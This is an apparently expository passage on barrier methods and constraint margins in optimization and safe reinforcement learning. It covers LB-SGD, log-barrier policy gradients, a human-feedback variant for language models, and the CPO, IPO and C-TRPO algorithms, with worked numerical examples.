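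The barrier does keep the solution away from boundaries that an optimal solution need not touch. *Central Path Art* (Catteau, Glancy and colleagues, 2025) reviews the proof for linear programs with a bounded feasible set: when several solutions are optimal, the central path leads to the one that maximizes the product of all the slacks that can be positive at an optimum. Suppose both products in the workshop earn 2 per day of machine time. Every plan without idle time is then optimal, and the simplex method would return a plan that makes only one product. The barrier method approaches an even split, so the idle time falls to zero while both products' shares stay well above zero.

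The relation s = μ/λ applies when the barrier is part of the objective. It does not directly apply to policy-training methods that build a barrier into the trust region, which is the set of new policies close enough to the current one that data from the current policy can predict their performance. It also does not directly apply to control barrier functions, which can allow a system's distance to the boundary to shrink exponentially.

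### Ways to guarantee a distance

The simplest way to keep a margin is to stop lowering μ. In a convex problem with m constraints, the resulting objective is at most m·μ worse than the optimum, but the margin's width depends on a multiplier that may be unknown or may change. If the multiplier never exceeds a known value Λ, setting μ = Λ·d guarantees a distance of at least d. To keep the machine at least 0.05 below its limit for every r up to 10, μ must be 0.5. The machine then runs at 0.95 when r = 10. When r = 1, it runs at only 0.5 and loses half its profit, because the barrier reduces profit by the same amount at both values of r.

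An inverse barrier sized for the same worst case leaves less unnecessary margin when r is small. It needs μ = 0.025, which gives a margin of 0.05 at r = 10 and 0.16 at r = 1. The margin still drops below 0.05 if r rises above 10.

Another option is to scale μ with the objective. If μ is always 0.1·r, the machine's margin is 0.1 at every r. Dividing the objective by its typical size before adding the barrier has the same effect, and it prevents a change of units from dollars to cents from cutting every margin to a hundredth. Scaling preserves the margins as long as the pressure on all constraints rises by the same factor. In the workshop, suppose the first product's earnings double from 2 to 4 while the second's stay at 1. At μ = 0.01, the idle time falls from about 0.005 to 0.0025, and the second product's share falls from 0.0099 to 0.0033. Doubling μ restores the idle time but raises the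 second product's share only to about 0.0067.

Giving each constraint its own weight, equal to the desired margin times its multiplier, would restore every margin. The multipliers are known only after the problem is solved, so the weights need repeated adjustment. If the adjustments converge, the result satisfies the same conditions as a solution of the problem with every limit tightened by the desired margin. Tightening the limits from the start is usually easier.

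Constraint tightening requires a slack of at least d instead of zero. Any method that satisfies the tightened constraint keeps that slack, however strongly the objective pushes toward the boundary. Tightening raises the minimum objective value by about λ·d for small d, where λ is the original constraint's multiplier, and by at least λ·d in a convex problem. For example, minimizing x²/2 subject to x ≥ 1 has a multiplier of 1, and tightening the limit to 1.1 raises the minimum by 0.105, compared with the estimate of 0.1.

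The estimate needs more care when several sets of multipliers fit the same solution. *Lagrange Multipliers with Optimal Sensitivity Properties in Constrained Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2004) shows that the set with the smallest norm gives the best rate of improvement per unit of constraint violation. Tightening a constraint can worsen the optimal value by more than that rate suggests. If the machine's limit appears twice in the problem, loosening one copy doesn't improve the optimal value, while tightening one copy worsens it by r per unit.

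Tightening fails if it leaves no feasible solution. For example, if the speed must lie between 0.95 and 1, a margin of 0.03 on each side leaves no allowed speed. Tightening also fails if the optimizer overshoots the tightened limit by more than the margin. The quadratic penalty with ρ = 10 overshoots by r/10, so with a margin of 0.1, the machine runs exactly at its true limit when r = 1 and exceeds it by 0.4 when r = 5.

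Replacing −μ·log(s) with −μ·log(s − d) keeps the barrier's smooth push and also guarantees a distance of at least d from the boundary. This is the same as tightening the constraint by d and then applying a logarithmic barrier. The margin is d + μ/r, and the loss is r·d + μ.

### Choosing the size of the tightening

Process engineers call the tightening of a constraint a back-off. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) notes that large back-offs ensure that the policy satisfies the constraints but make it too cautious, while small ones allow higher rewards but don't guarantee that it satisfies them. The paper's method adjusts the back-offs until the estimated probability of satisfying the constraints reaches a chosen level.

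The size of the margin can come from a model of the uncertainty. *Sensitivity-Based Tube NMPC for Cooperative Aerial Structures Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) calculates how much each constraint value changes when the uncertain physical parameters change, then multiplies this sensitivity by the size of the uncertainty to get the margin. A constraint that barely depends on those parameters therefore gets almost no margin. The calculation uses a linear approximation, so it is accurate only when the system is mildly nonlinear. The paper uses simulations with randomly drawn parameters to check larger deviations.

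A constant margin can be larger than necessary when the uncertainty varies. *Optimal Battery Bidding under Decision-Dependent State-of-Charge Uncertainties* (2026) considers a battery whose charge the operator can only estimate, where a constant margin on the charge limits makes bids and operation too conservative. One alternative updates the margin as the battery runs. Another models how the margin depends on the operating plan, so the optimizer can steer the battery toward high or low charge, where the estimate is more certain and the required margin is smaller.

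The right margin can also change over time. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that learned a margin of 0.026 for antibody production, with an average violation cost of 0.53. The method kept monitoring this cost, and when the uncertainty changed, it learned a new margin of 0.021, with an average cost of 0.38.

### Duplicated and rescaled constraints

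A barrier has one term per constraint, so the margin depends on how the problem is written. If the machine's limit appears k times, the barrier term becomes −kμ·log(1 − x) and the margin becomes kμ/r. With μ = 0.1 and r = 1, five copies widen the margin from 0.1 to 0.5, although the feasible set is the same. The multiplier r is divided equally among the copies, so each has a multiplier of r/5.

A redundant constraint can affect the margin even if it isn't an exact copy of another. Adding x ≤ 1.1, which can never be active, widens it from 0.1 to about 0.16.

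Extra margin from one constraint can reduce the margin from another. Suppose x must lie between 0 and 1 and there is no objective. The barrier puts x at 0.5, but including the upper limit nine times moves x to 0.1. Duplicate constraints can even change where the central path ends. In the workshop with two equally profitable products, including x ≥ 0 twice moves the final split from half each to two thirds for the first product and one third for the second.

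*U-Examples* (Hosseini, 2026) reviews an extreme case by Deza, Nematollahi and Terlaky, who took a slightly tilted cube in n dimensions and added many redundant constraints just outside some of its faces. The feasible set stayed the same, but the central path passed close to all 2ⁿ corners before it reached the solution. In practice, solvers remove redundant constraints in a preparatory step called presolve. Presolve helps when μ goes to zero, but at a fixed μ it also removes any margin that the redundant constraints provided. Increasing a constraint's weight is a more reliable way to widen its margin.

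Rescaling a constraint has a different effect. Writing the machine's limit as 1,000x ≤ 1,000 multiplies the slack by 1,000 and divides the multiplier by 1,000. The logarithmic barrier still leaves a slack of 0.1 in units of speed, which is 100 in the new units. The inverse barrier's margin falls from 0.32 to 0.01 in units of speed, because the barrier term is now 1,000 times weaker. A tightening of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0001 if someone forgets to convert it to the new units.

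Even with a logarithmic barrier, rewriting a constraint can move the solution unless the rewrite only multiplies the constraint by a positive constant. For example, (1 − x)³ ≥ 0 allows the same speeds as x ≤ 1, but its logarithm is three times log(1 − x), so the margin triples. Combining constraints can also make the method converge to a point that isn't a local solution. Forsgren and colleagues consider minimizing x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁·x₂ ≥ 0. The feasible set includes all points where both variables are negative, so the objective can fall without limit. Where both variables are positive, however, the barrier is the same as for the separate constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, and a run that starts there can converge to the origin.

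### When a margin is worth its cost

If a constraint is exact, a margin reduces performance without any benefit, because the best feasible solution is on the boundary and each unit of distance from it worsens the objective by about λ. *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (2025) notes that tightening usually hurts performance, so its method looks for the smallest tightening that still covers the noise. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) tightens limits on a system's state but not on its inputs, since input limits typically represent what the actuators can physically do.

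The objection is no longer convincing when the constraint's data are slightly wrong. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard test collection. According to MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, changing the uncertain coefficients by 0.01% could make the optimal solutions of 13 of these problems violate some constraints by 50% or more. This can happen when a constraint keeps the difference between two large quantities small. If two flows of about 5,000 may differ by at most 1, an error of 0.01% in one coefficient shifts the difference by 0.5, half the allowed amount.

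Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then computed robust solutions, which satisfy the constraints for every plausible value of the data, and found that these were almost as good as the original optima. A uniform margin might not achieve this, because the margin required can depend on the solution. In the example with the two flows, a plan with smaller flows needs a smaller margin. According to MOSEK, a small adjustment to the original solution is sometimes not enough, and only a completely different solution is feasible for the changed data.

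Errors in measurement or execution require a margin of a definite width, which a fixed logarithmic barrier does not guarantee. Suppose the machine's true speed can exceed its setting by 0.02. Tightening the limit by 0.02 prevents every violation and worsens the objective by 0.02·r. The barrier with μ = 0.1 also prevents violations at r = 1, where its margin is 0.1, but above r = 5 the margin is less than 0.02 and the machine can exceed its limit. Noise in the slack measurements also makes the barrier's gradient uncertain. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) handles this noise by adapting the step size so that the search stays feasible with high probability.

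## Using a barrier when the constraints can only be measured with noise

A solver that has formulas for the constraints can check a step before taking it, but someone tuning a real machine often has to run it at a new setting to learn the slack there. Each reading is noisy, and a trial beyond the limit is a real violation. Researchers call this problem safe learning, and it requires every setting tried to be feasible, not just the final one. Usmanova and colleagues designed the LB-SGD algorithm for this problem. It applies stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on noisy gradient estimates) to the logarithmic barrier.

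### The steps of LB-SGD

At each point, the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Measure the objective's gradient and every constraint's slack and gradient n times, and average the readings. This reduces noise with standard deviation σ to σ/√n.
2. Form the barrier gradient. For a minimized objective, this is the objective's gradient minus, for each constraint, μ times the slack's gradient divided by the slack.
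3. Subtract an allowance for noise from each estimated slack. The result is a pessimistic slack, which the true slack exceeds with high probability.
4. Choose a step that can use up at most half of any slack.
5. Move against the barrier gradient.

The fourth step needs a bound on how far the slack can fall. Let s be the pessimistic slack, θ a pessimistic estimate of how fast the slack changes along the step, and M an upper limit on how quickly that rate can itself change. Over a distance d, the slack falls by at most θ·d + M·d²/2. LB-SGD allows a distance of at most

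d = s/(2θ + √(s·M)),

which keeps the fall to s/2 or less.

In the machine problem, the slack falls by as much as the speed rises, so θ = 1 and M = 0. Suppose one reading gives a slack of 0.1, the noise σ is 0.02, and the operator accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of overestimating the slack. The allowance is σ·√(ln 1,000), or 0.053. The pessimistic slack is 0.047, and the speed may rise by at most 0.024. Averaging 16 readings cuts the allowance to 0.013 and permits a rise of up to 0.043.

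These chances add up over constraints and steps. To keep the total risk at 1% over 1,000 steps with one constraint, the operator can accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance at each step. This raises the allowance from 2.6σ to 3.4σ, so a long run requires little extra caution.

A second limit on the step size accounts for the barrier's curvature, so that each step lowers the barrier objective instead of overshooting its minimum. For the machine, this limit caps the factor that multiplies the gradient at s²/(8μ), where s is the slack. With μ = 0.01, the cap is 0.125 at a slack of 0.1 and 0.00125 at a slack of 0.01.

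The proof of feasibility relies on the step rule, not the barrier. From a feasible point, a step in any direction that uses at most half the slack reaches another feasible point. The barrier is there to keep the steps from becoming too small. If the algorithm followed the objective alone, the slack could halve at every step, the steps would shrink with it, and the search could stall at the first boundary it approached, even if moving along that boundary would still improve the objective.

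### What the guarantee assumes

The user needs a strictly feasible starting point and upper bounds on the noise and on each function's smoothness constant (M above). Overestimating M keeps the steps safe but makes them shorter than necessary, whereas underestimating it can allow a step that violates a constraint.

The feasible set must also be bounded. The remaining assumption is that, at every feasible point, one direction leads away from all nearby constraints, increasing each slack at a rate above some positive number l. In a convex problem, the direction toward the strictly feasible starting point always works. With a single constraint, the assumption only requires that the constraint's gradient not vanish near the boundary. A narrow corridor can violate the assumption, because moving away from one wall means moving toward the other.

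### Why noise hurts most near the boundary

The barrier gradient divides one noisy number by another, and errors in the denominator don't average out. Suppose each reading of the slack s is 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low, equally often. At a true slack of 0.1, the average of 1/s is 10.1 instead of 10. At a true slack of 0.02, the readings are 0.03 and 0.01, and 1/s averages 67 instead of 50. If the error exceeds the slack, a reading can be negative, and the barrier term then pushes toward the constraint limit. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues replaced readings below a small positive threshold with the threshold.

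They bound the resulting bias, the average error of the barrier gradient, by μ·L·σ/s² per constraint, where L is the constraint's steepest slope, σ is the noise left after averaging, and s is the slack. With μ = 0.01, L = 1 and σ = 0.02, the bound is 0.02 at a slack of 0.1 and 0.5 at a slack of 0.02. The barrier's push, μ/s, is 0.1 and 0.5 at these points, so the bias can be up to a fifth of the push at a slack of 0.1 and as large as the push at 0.02.

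The formula is a useful guide only when the noise is much smaller than the slack. With normally distributed noise, the expected value of 1/s over the readings isn't finite, because a reading can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

To hold the error constant as the slack s shrinks, σ/√n must shrink in proportion to s², so n must grow in proportion to 1/s⁴. Halving the slack therefore requires 16 times as many measurements. In the example above, bringing the bias bound back down to 0.02 at a slack of 0.02 requires 625 readings per step instead of one. Errors in the constraint's gradient matter less because the barrier multiplies them by μ/s rather than μ/s². Averaging reduces only random errors, and a later section covers the others.

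### How much slack the iterates keep

Because the cost rises so steeply, a bound on the number of measurements requires a lower limit on the slack. Usmanova and colleagues prove one. If μ is small enough and the measurements are accurate enough, then with high probability every slack stays at or above c·μ throughout the run, where

c = ½·(l/(4L(2m + 1)))^m

and m is the number of constraints. The ratio l/L is at most 1. Even at that best value, c collapses as constraints are added:

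| Constraints m | c | Guaranteed slack at μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.00042 |
| 2 | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
| 3 | 0.000023 | 0.00000023 |

The exponent m comes from the structure of the proof. Once the smallest slack falls below some multiple of μ, the barrier dominates the gradient and the product of the small slacks can no longer fall. A single slack can still shrink while others grow, so in the worst case one constraint takes the combined loss of all of them. Taking the guarantee literally and budgeting measurements in proportion to 1/s⁴ would require about ten trillion times as many per step for three constraints as for one.

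The constraints have far more slack at the point where the search settles. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove that if μ is small, every slack is at least μ·l/(m·L) wherever the barrier's gradient is zero. With three constraints and l = L, this bound is μ/3. The collapse in the table therefore describes the worst moment during the search, and a typical run may never come close to it.

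### The price of staying feasible

Let ε be the error that the user tolerates in the result. For nonconvex problems, this means that the conditions for a local solution hold to within ε. LB-SGD sets μ = ε and needs a number of steps proportional to ε⁻³, each with a batch of measurements proportional to ε⁻⁴, so the total number of measurements grows as about ε⁻⁷. For unconstrained problems, the best possible total with noisy gradients grows as ε⁻⁴. Halving the error therefore requires about 128 times as many measurements with LB-SGD, compared with 16 times as many in the unconstrained case. For convex problems, the total for LB-SGD falls to about ε⁻⁶.

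The comparison shows how many measurements LB-SGD needs, but not whether another safe method could need fewer. Usmanova and colleagues knew of no lower bound for safe convex optimization with unknown constraints and noisy function values.

If only function values are available, LB-SGD estimates gradients by measuring at nearby points in random directions. This multiplies the total number of measurements by d², where d is the number of variables. The nearby points must also be feasible, so LB-SGD places them at a fixed distance. It limits this distance with a formula like the one it uses for its steps. Drawing the points from a normal distribution, which is more common, would occasionally place one beyond the limit.

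### Tests against Bayesian optimization and on simulated robots

The main alternative for safe learning is safe Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to all measurements so far and tries only points that the model predicts to be safe. Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with two such methods, SafeOpt and LineBO, averaging over 10 runs on each problem. LineBO searches along one line at a time. The table shows computing times. For the problems in four variables, the SafeOpt times are for a faster heuristic version.

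| Problem | Variables | LB-SGD | LineBO | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic objective in a box | 4 | 0.8 s | 41 s | 213 s |
| Rosenbrock function (a standard nonconvex test), two ball-shaped limits | 4 | 0.3 s | 13 s | 63 s |
| Inverted bell curve, one ellipsoidal limit | 20 | 2.7 s | 1,038 s | not run |

LB-SGD also needed fewer measurements than SafeOpt and LineBO on the quadratic problem with four variables. On the Rosenbrock function, it did better than SafeOpt and roughly as well as LineBO. In the third problem, LineBO tended to get stuck on the boundary, where the solution lay, because few random lines led to a better feasible point. When the researchers loosened the constraint so that the solution lay well inside the feasible region, LineBO was very efficient. SafeOpt has an advantage that computing times don't reflect, since it looks for the global optimum while LB-SGD finds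 only a local one.

In the quadratic problem, the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and LB-SGD took one or two measurements per step, far fewer than its guarantee requires. These tests show that the method can work well with small batches when the noise is low, but they don't cover cases where the noise is about as large as the slack.

The reinforcement-learning test used Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The researchers combined LB-SGD with LAMBDA, which learns a model of the environment from camera images and trains the policy on simulated experience from that model. The policy had about 588,400 parameters. To obtain a safe start, they first trained on an easier task with a larger goal area, then switched to a smaller one. They tested three types of robot, with five random seeds each.

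After the switch, LB-SGD kept the cost within its limit on all three robots. Under the comparison method, an augmented Lagrangian (which combines a penalty with an adjustable multiplier), costs rose rapidly while the multiplier was relearned. LB-SGD ended with slightly less reward. Its guarantee did not apply, because a learned model gives biased estimates of cost and the noise may not have the assumed form. The result is evidence that the barrier can keep a large policy feasible in practice when training starts from a safe policy.

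### Log-barrier policy gradients with a guarantee

Ni and Kamgarpour extended the theory to constrained Markov decision processes. Their version of LB-SGD runs the current policy for a batch of trajectories, averages the discounted costs to estimate the slack, and estimates the gradients from the same data. It doesn't need a simulator that can be reset to arbitrary states. As before, the limit applies to the expected total cost, not to each trajectory.

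The policy provably stays feasible at every step with high probability and ends close to the best policy, using about ε⁻⁶ trajectories. The general analysis guarantees only a local solution and requires about ε⁻⁷. The improvement depends on the further assumptions that the policy keeps exploring and that the family of policies is rich enough to approximate the best one. Common policies that turn scores into action probabilities violate the exploration assumption as they become deterministic.

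An earlier algorithm, C-NPG-PDA, needs fewer trajectories, about ε⁻⁴, but it guarantees zero violation only on average over the run, so slack in one iteration can offset a violation in another. Guaranteeing feasibility at every iteration takes ε⁻² times as many trajectories, or 100 times as many at ε = 0.1 if the constants are equal.

The constants in the bound on the number of trajectories are large. With one constraint, the bound grows like the 22nd power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10²². The bound shows how the number of trajectories scales with ε, but it can't be used to plan an experiment.

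Ni and Kamgarpour also consider problems where no direction leads away from all nearby constraints. In one of their examples, the problem is to minimize y subject to y³ + x ≥ 0 and y³ − 2x ≥ 0. The feasible set narrows to a sharp point at the solution, (0, 0), where the two constraints' gradients point in opposite directions. The barrier minimizer is at y = 6μ, and its smaller slack is 162μ³, or about 0.00016 at μ = 0.01. If the number of measurements needed grows like 1/s⁴ for a slack of s, this slack needs about 15 million times as many as a slack of 0.01. In general, without such a direction, the slack they guarantee shrinks exponentially in 1/μ, and the batch size they prescribe grows like e^(4/μ).

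Their experiment used a grid of 36 cells in which an agent had to reach a goal while limiting its time in two penalized areas. One move in ten went in a random direction. With μ = 0.01, they needed 3,000 trajectories per iteration for accurate estimates near the boundary. After 4,000 iterations, or 12 million trajectories, the smallest slack was about 0.02. A competing primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier alongside the policy, was still about 0.5 from the boundary.

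Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), a simpler barrier method that the next section covers, came closer to the best reward and did so faster. The researchers tuned its fixed step sizes by hand to avoid violations, whereas LB-SGD computed its own. All the methods satisfied the constraints in the reported runs, but Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that estimation errors can occasionally produce an infeasible policy with any of them. Their remedy is to return to an earlier policy, collect more samples and take smaller steps. If even one infeasible policy is unacceptable, the batches need to be larger from the start.

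### Avoiding the division by the slack

Part of this difficulty comes from the barrier itself. Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, replace it with a Lagrangian, the objective plus a multiplier λ times the constraint function. Its gradient does not divide by the slack, so noise does not grow near the boundary. They start with a λ that is too large, which keeps the solution well inside the limit, and lower it cautiously, rather than raising λ after a violation.

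Consider minimizing (x − 2)²/2 subject to x ≤ 1. For a given λ, the Lagrangian's minimum is at x = 2 − λ, so the slack is λ − 1 and the correct multiplier is 1. Every λ above 1 gives a feasible solution. In this problem, their rule lowers λ by an eighth of the current slack, so the slack shrinks by an eighth each time. Starting from λ = 2, it takes 35 reductions to bring the slack down to 0.01, and λ never falls below 1. Between reductions, the search for the new minimum stays within a ball around the current point that is small enough to contain no infeasible points.

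The method only has to measure the slack s to within about an eighth of its value, so the number of slack measurements grows like 1/s². Halving the slack therefore requires 4 times as many measurements instead of 16. The total numbers of measurements, ignoring constants and logarithms, compare as follows.

| Problem type | LB-SGD | Safe primal-dual, one constraint | Safe primal-dual, several constraints |
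|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) | ε⁻⁵ | ε⁻² | ε⁻³ |
| Convex | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁵ |
| Nonconvex | ε⁻⁷ | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁷ |

The method combines several constraints into one smoothed maximum, which worsens its guarantee by a factor of 1/ε and removes its advantage in the nonconvex case. Policy training is usually nonconvex, so the method offers little or no gain there. It also runs two or three nested loops, which makes it harder to use on a system that changes during the run. It has the better guarantee for tuning a device with one critical limit and a roughly convex objective.

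### Constraints that people judge

In some problems, nobody can measure the slack directly. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers language models trained on people's judgments of their responses. The objective is helpfulness, the constraints require a minimum level of harmlessness, and the only data are yes-or-no answers.

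In ZO-LBPG, several evaluators judge whether a response meets the harmlessness requirement, and the algorithm converts the share of positive answers into a slack. Under the usual logistic model, 50% corresponds to a slack of zero and 73% to a slack of 1. To estimate gradients, the algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction, generates a second response with the same random seed, and collects a judgment of which response is better. Sharing the seed reduces noise because the responses then differ only where the policies do. People also see responses from the altered policies, so the guarantee covers those policies too.

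LB-SGD uses the pessimistic slack only to choose its step size. ZO-LBPG also divides by it in the barrier gradient, so measurement errors tend to make the push away from the boundary too strong instead of too weak. The analysis confirms that the slack is the bottleneck, because it must be accurate to the order of μ², while the gradients only need accuracy of order μ. In total, the method needs about ε⁻⁶ trajectories, as with directly measured costs, but about ε⁻⁸ human answers. The extra factor of ε⁻² arises because converting a share of answers into a slack introduces a bias when there are few evaluators, and judging more responses doesn't remove it.

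Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method on an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. Over 2,000 iterations and ten seeds, 66.6% of the primal-dual method's policies were infeasible at low noise and 68.9% at high noise. ZO-LBPG had no infeasible policies, and the smallest slack of any altered policy was 0.048, but it ended further from the best reward than the primal-dual method did.

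They then adjusted eight parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, for 300 iterations with three seeds. Other models simulated the human judges.

| Method | Final helpfulness (start: 2.39) | Infeasible policies | Smallest estimated slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 2.74 | 0% | 0.025 |
| Primal-dual | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |

The primal-dual method's feasible policies alone averaged 2.86, still above ZO-LBPG's final score. If violations during training are harmless and someone can check the policies before use, picking a feasible one from the primal-dual run would give a more helpful model. ZO-LBPG is worth the large number of judgments it needs when people are exposed to the policies during training. Each iteration required 256 judgments on each of 1,024 responses and two sets of 256 on each of 512 pairs, or about 157 million simulated judgments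 over a full run.

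## Training a policy under a cost limit: CPO, IPO and C-TRPO

Log-barrier policy gradients can keep every policy feasible with high probability, but needed millions of trajectories on a 36-cell grid. Three less demanding algorithms update a neural-network policy from one modest batch of data at a time, but their guarantees are weaker. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) imposes the cost limit as a condition on each update. *IPO*, short for interior-point policy optimization (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019), adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) introduces C-TRPO, which puts the barrier into the distance measure that limits the size of each update.

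### Predicting a new policy's cost from old data

All three algorithms use advantages to estimate how a new policy would perform before running it. The cost advantage of an action is how much more cost it leads to, on average, than the current policy's usual behavior in the same state. To calculate K, the predicted change in expected cost, an update averages these advantages over the states in the current data, weighting each action by how often the new policy would choose it, and divides by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The same calculation with rewards gives R, the predicted change in expected return.

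The prediction ignores the fact that a new policy also visits different states. For example, if a delivery robot takes a shortcut more often, it spends more time in the alley behind the shortcut, where there is little old data. The error is small as long as the two policies are similar, so the algorithms keep each new policy within a trust region around the current one.

Similarity is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. D is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the visited states. A typical limit on D is δ = 0.01, which would let a policy shift a choice between two actions from 50–50 to about 57–43.

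The constrained algorithms build on two standard ones that have no cost limit. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) maximizes R subject to D ≤ δ. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) drops the condition on D and clips the objective instead, so that changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction doesn't increase the objective further. PPO is simpler because it needs only ordinary gradients. The constrained versions compare as follows, where s is the current policy's slack, and t and β are positive settings.

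| Method | Maximizes | Conditions on the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | R | D ≤ δ |
| CPO | R | D ≤ δ and K ≤ s |
| IPO | clipped R + (1/t)·log(new policy's slack) | none, but clipping discourages large changes |
| C-TRPO | R | D + β·B ≤ δ, where B is a barrier term that depends on K and s |

### CPO: a limit on the predicted cost

For a single cost limit, CPO repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy, and estimate its slack, the gradients of its return and cost, and the curvature of D.
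2. Replace R and K with straight-line approximations and D with a quadratic one.
3. If some policy in the trust region meets the approximate cost limit, calculate the best one. With one constraint, a formula gives the answer.
4. If none does, take a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward.
5. Shorten the step until the sampled estimates of K and D meet their conditions.

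CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch in step 3 of every update. A primal-dual method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, so the multiplier can lag behind when the policy suddenly learns a behavior with higher reward and higher cost.

CPO controls the predicted cost, but the true cost can be higher. Achiam and colleagues prove that, after an exact update, the expected cost is at most

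limit + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140. If no single step can cost more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound rules nothing out. At γ = 0.995, the value in the CPO experiments, the term grows to about 563, while the largest possible total is 200.

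If ε stayed the same, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to reduce the term from 140 to 1. In fact δ can shrink by less than this, because ε also falls as the policies become more alike. But the bound assumes exact averages and an exact solution, so sampling errors and the approximations in step 2 can add to the overshoot.

Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that does guarantee feasibility. It requires K plus an error term, √2·γ·ε/(1 − γ)² times √D, to be no larger than the slack. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the coefficient of √D is about 1,400. Even with no predicted rise in cost, a slack of 10 limits D to about 0.00005, and a slack of 1 limits it to about 0.0000005. The permitted D shrinks with the square of the slack, so this update slows down near the boundary, as an interior method would. Achiam and colleagues used the fixed trust region instead because these steps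 would be too small in practice.

The practical CPO algorithm is therefore not an interior method. *Constrained Policy Optimization* describes CPO in its related-work section as guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training, but the phrase "near-constraint satisfaction" in its abstract is more accurate.

CPO's constraint also changes the update only when the policy is near the limit. If every policy in the trust region satisfies the approximate cost limit, CPO takes the same step as TRPO. In the machine problem from earlier sections, suppose the speed x is a policy with cost x and limit 1. Let D be half the squared change in speed and δ be 0.005, so that an update can change the speed by at most 0.1. From a speed of 0.05, CPO takes nine full steps to 0.95. The tenth step is shorter and ends exactly on the limit. The policy then has no slack, so if cost predictions are too low as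 often as too high, about half of the errors cause a violation.

In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues left a margin by constraining an upper bound on the cost. To form this bound, they added to each step's cost the probability, according to a learned model, of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This constraint tightening made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. It also gives the algorithm a smoother signal, because the cost starts to rise before the agent reaches an unsafe state. They also applied extra discounting to later costs when estimating cost advantages. Without it, the estimated cost gradients were much too large for the more complex robots, and CPO took unsafe steps.

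### IPO: a barrier in the objective

IPO runs the current policy, estimates advantages and expected costs, and takes gradient steps on the PPO objective plus log(slack)/t for each constraint. The setting t is the inverse of the barrier weight μ. Each additional constraint only adds another logarithm to the objective, whereas CPO with several constraints must solve a small optimization problem at each update.

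The barrier leaves its usual slack of μ/λ, which here is 1/(t·λ). An interior-point solver would shrink this slack by raising t in stages, but Liu and colleagues keep t fixed for each task. They find that a larger t gives higher reward and higher cost but slows convergence, and they suggest a binary search for a good value.

The offset can be large when the limit has little effect on reward. In one task, a simulated agent collected apples and could hit at most one bomb per episode on average. The constrained algorithms earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained ones, which suggests a multiplier near zero. CPO's average still rose to about one bomb per episode, while IPO's fell to about 0.25.

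Liu and colleagues state in their main theorem that IPO's objective value is within m/t of the best feasible value, where m is the number of constraints. This is the m·μ bound, which requires convexity. In the proof, they assume that a point where the barrier objective has zero slope minimizes the Lagrangian, but the objective of a neural-network policy is generally not convex in the policy's parameters.

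The bound can fail when the problem is to maximize x² subject to x ≥ −2 and x ≤ 1. With t = 100, the theorem bounds the shortfall from the best feasible value by 0.02. A run that starts at x = 0.5 stops at about x = 0.995, where the objective is 0.99. The best feasible value is 4, at x = −2, so the shortfall is about 3. The bound fails because the stopping point maximizes the Lagrangian (written for minimizing −x²), while the proof assumes that it minimizes the Lagrangian.

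Even where the m/t bound holds, it applies only to the clipped objective of a single update. Clipping makes this objective flat once the action probabilities have changed enough, so a policy can nearly maximize it without having a true return near the best possible. The bound is therefore a useful guide to how t trades reward against slack, but it does not guarantee the quality of a trained policy.

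### What IPO code does above the limit

IPO's logarithmic barrier is undefined once the estimated cost exceeds the limit, which can happen because of a bad update, a noisy estimate or an infeasible starting policy. The published algorithm includes no step for this case, so anyone who implements it has to add one, and the behavior after a violation depends on that choice.

OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, avoids the logarithm altogether. Its IPO code calculates a penalty weight,

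p = κ/(limit − average episode cost),

where κ is a setting, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If p is negative or above a chosen maximum, the code sets it to that maximum. It then trains the policy on (reward advantage − p·cost advantage)/(1 + p).

Below the limit, p is the slope of a logarithmic barrier with weight κ, up to a maximum. Suppose the limit is 25, κ is 1 and the maximum p is 10. Then p is 0.1 at a cost of 15, 1 at 24 and 10 at 24.9. It stays at 10 for all higher costs, including those over the limit. The code therefore applies a barrier until the cost is within 0.1 of the limit, then a linear penalty. This penalty fails to enforce the limit if an extra unit of cost brings more than 10 units of reward.

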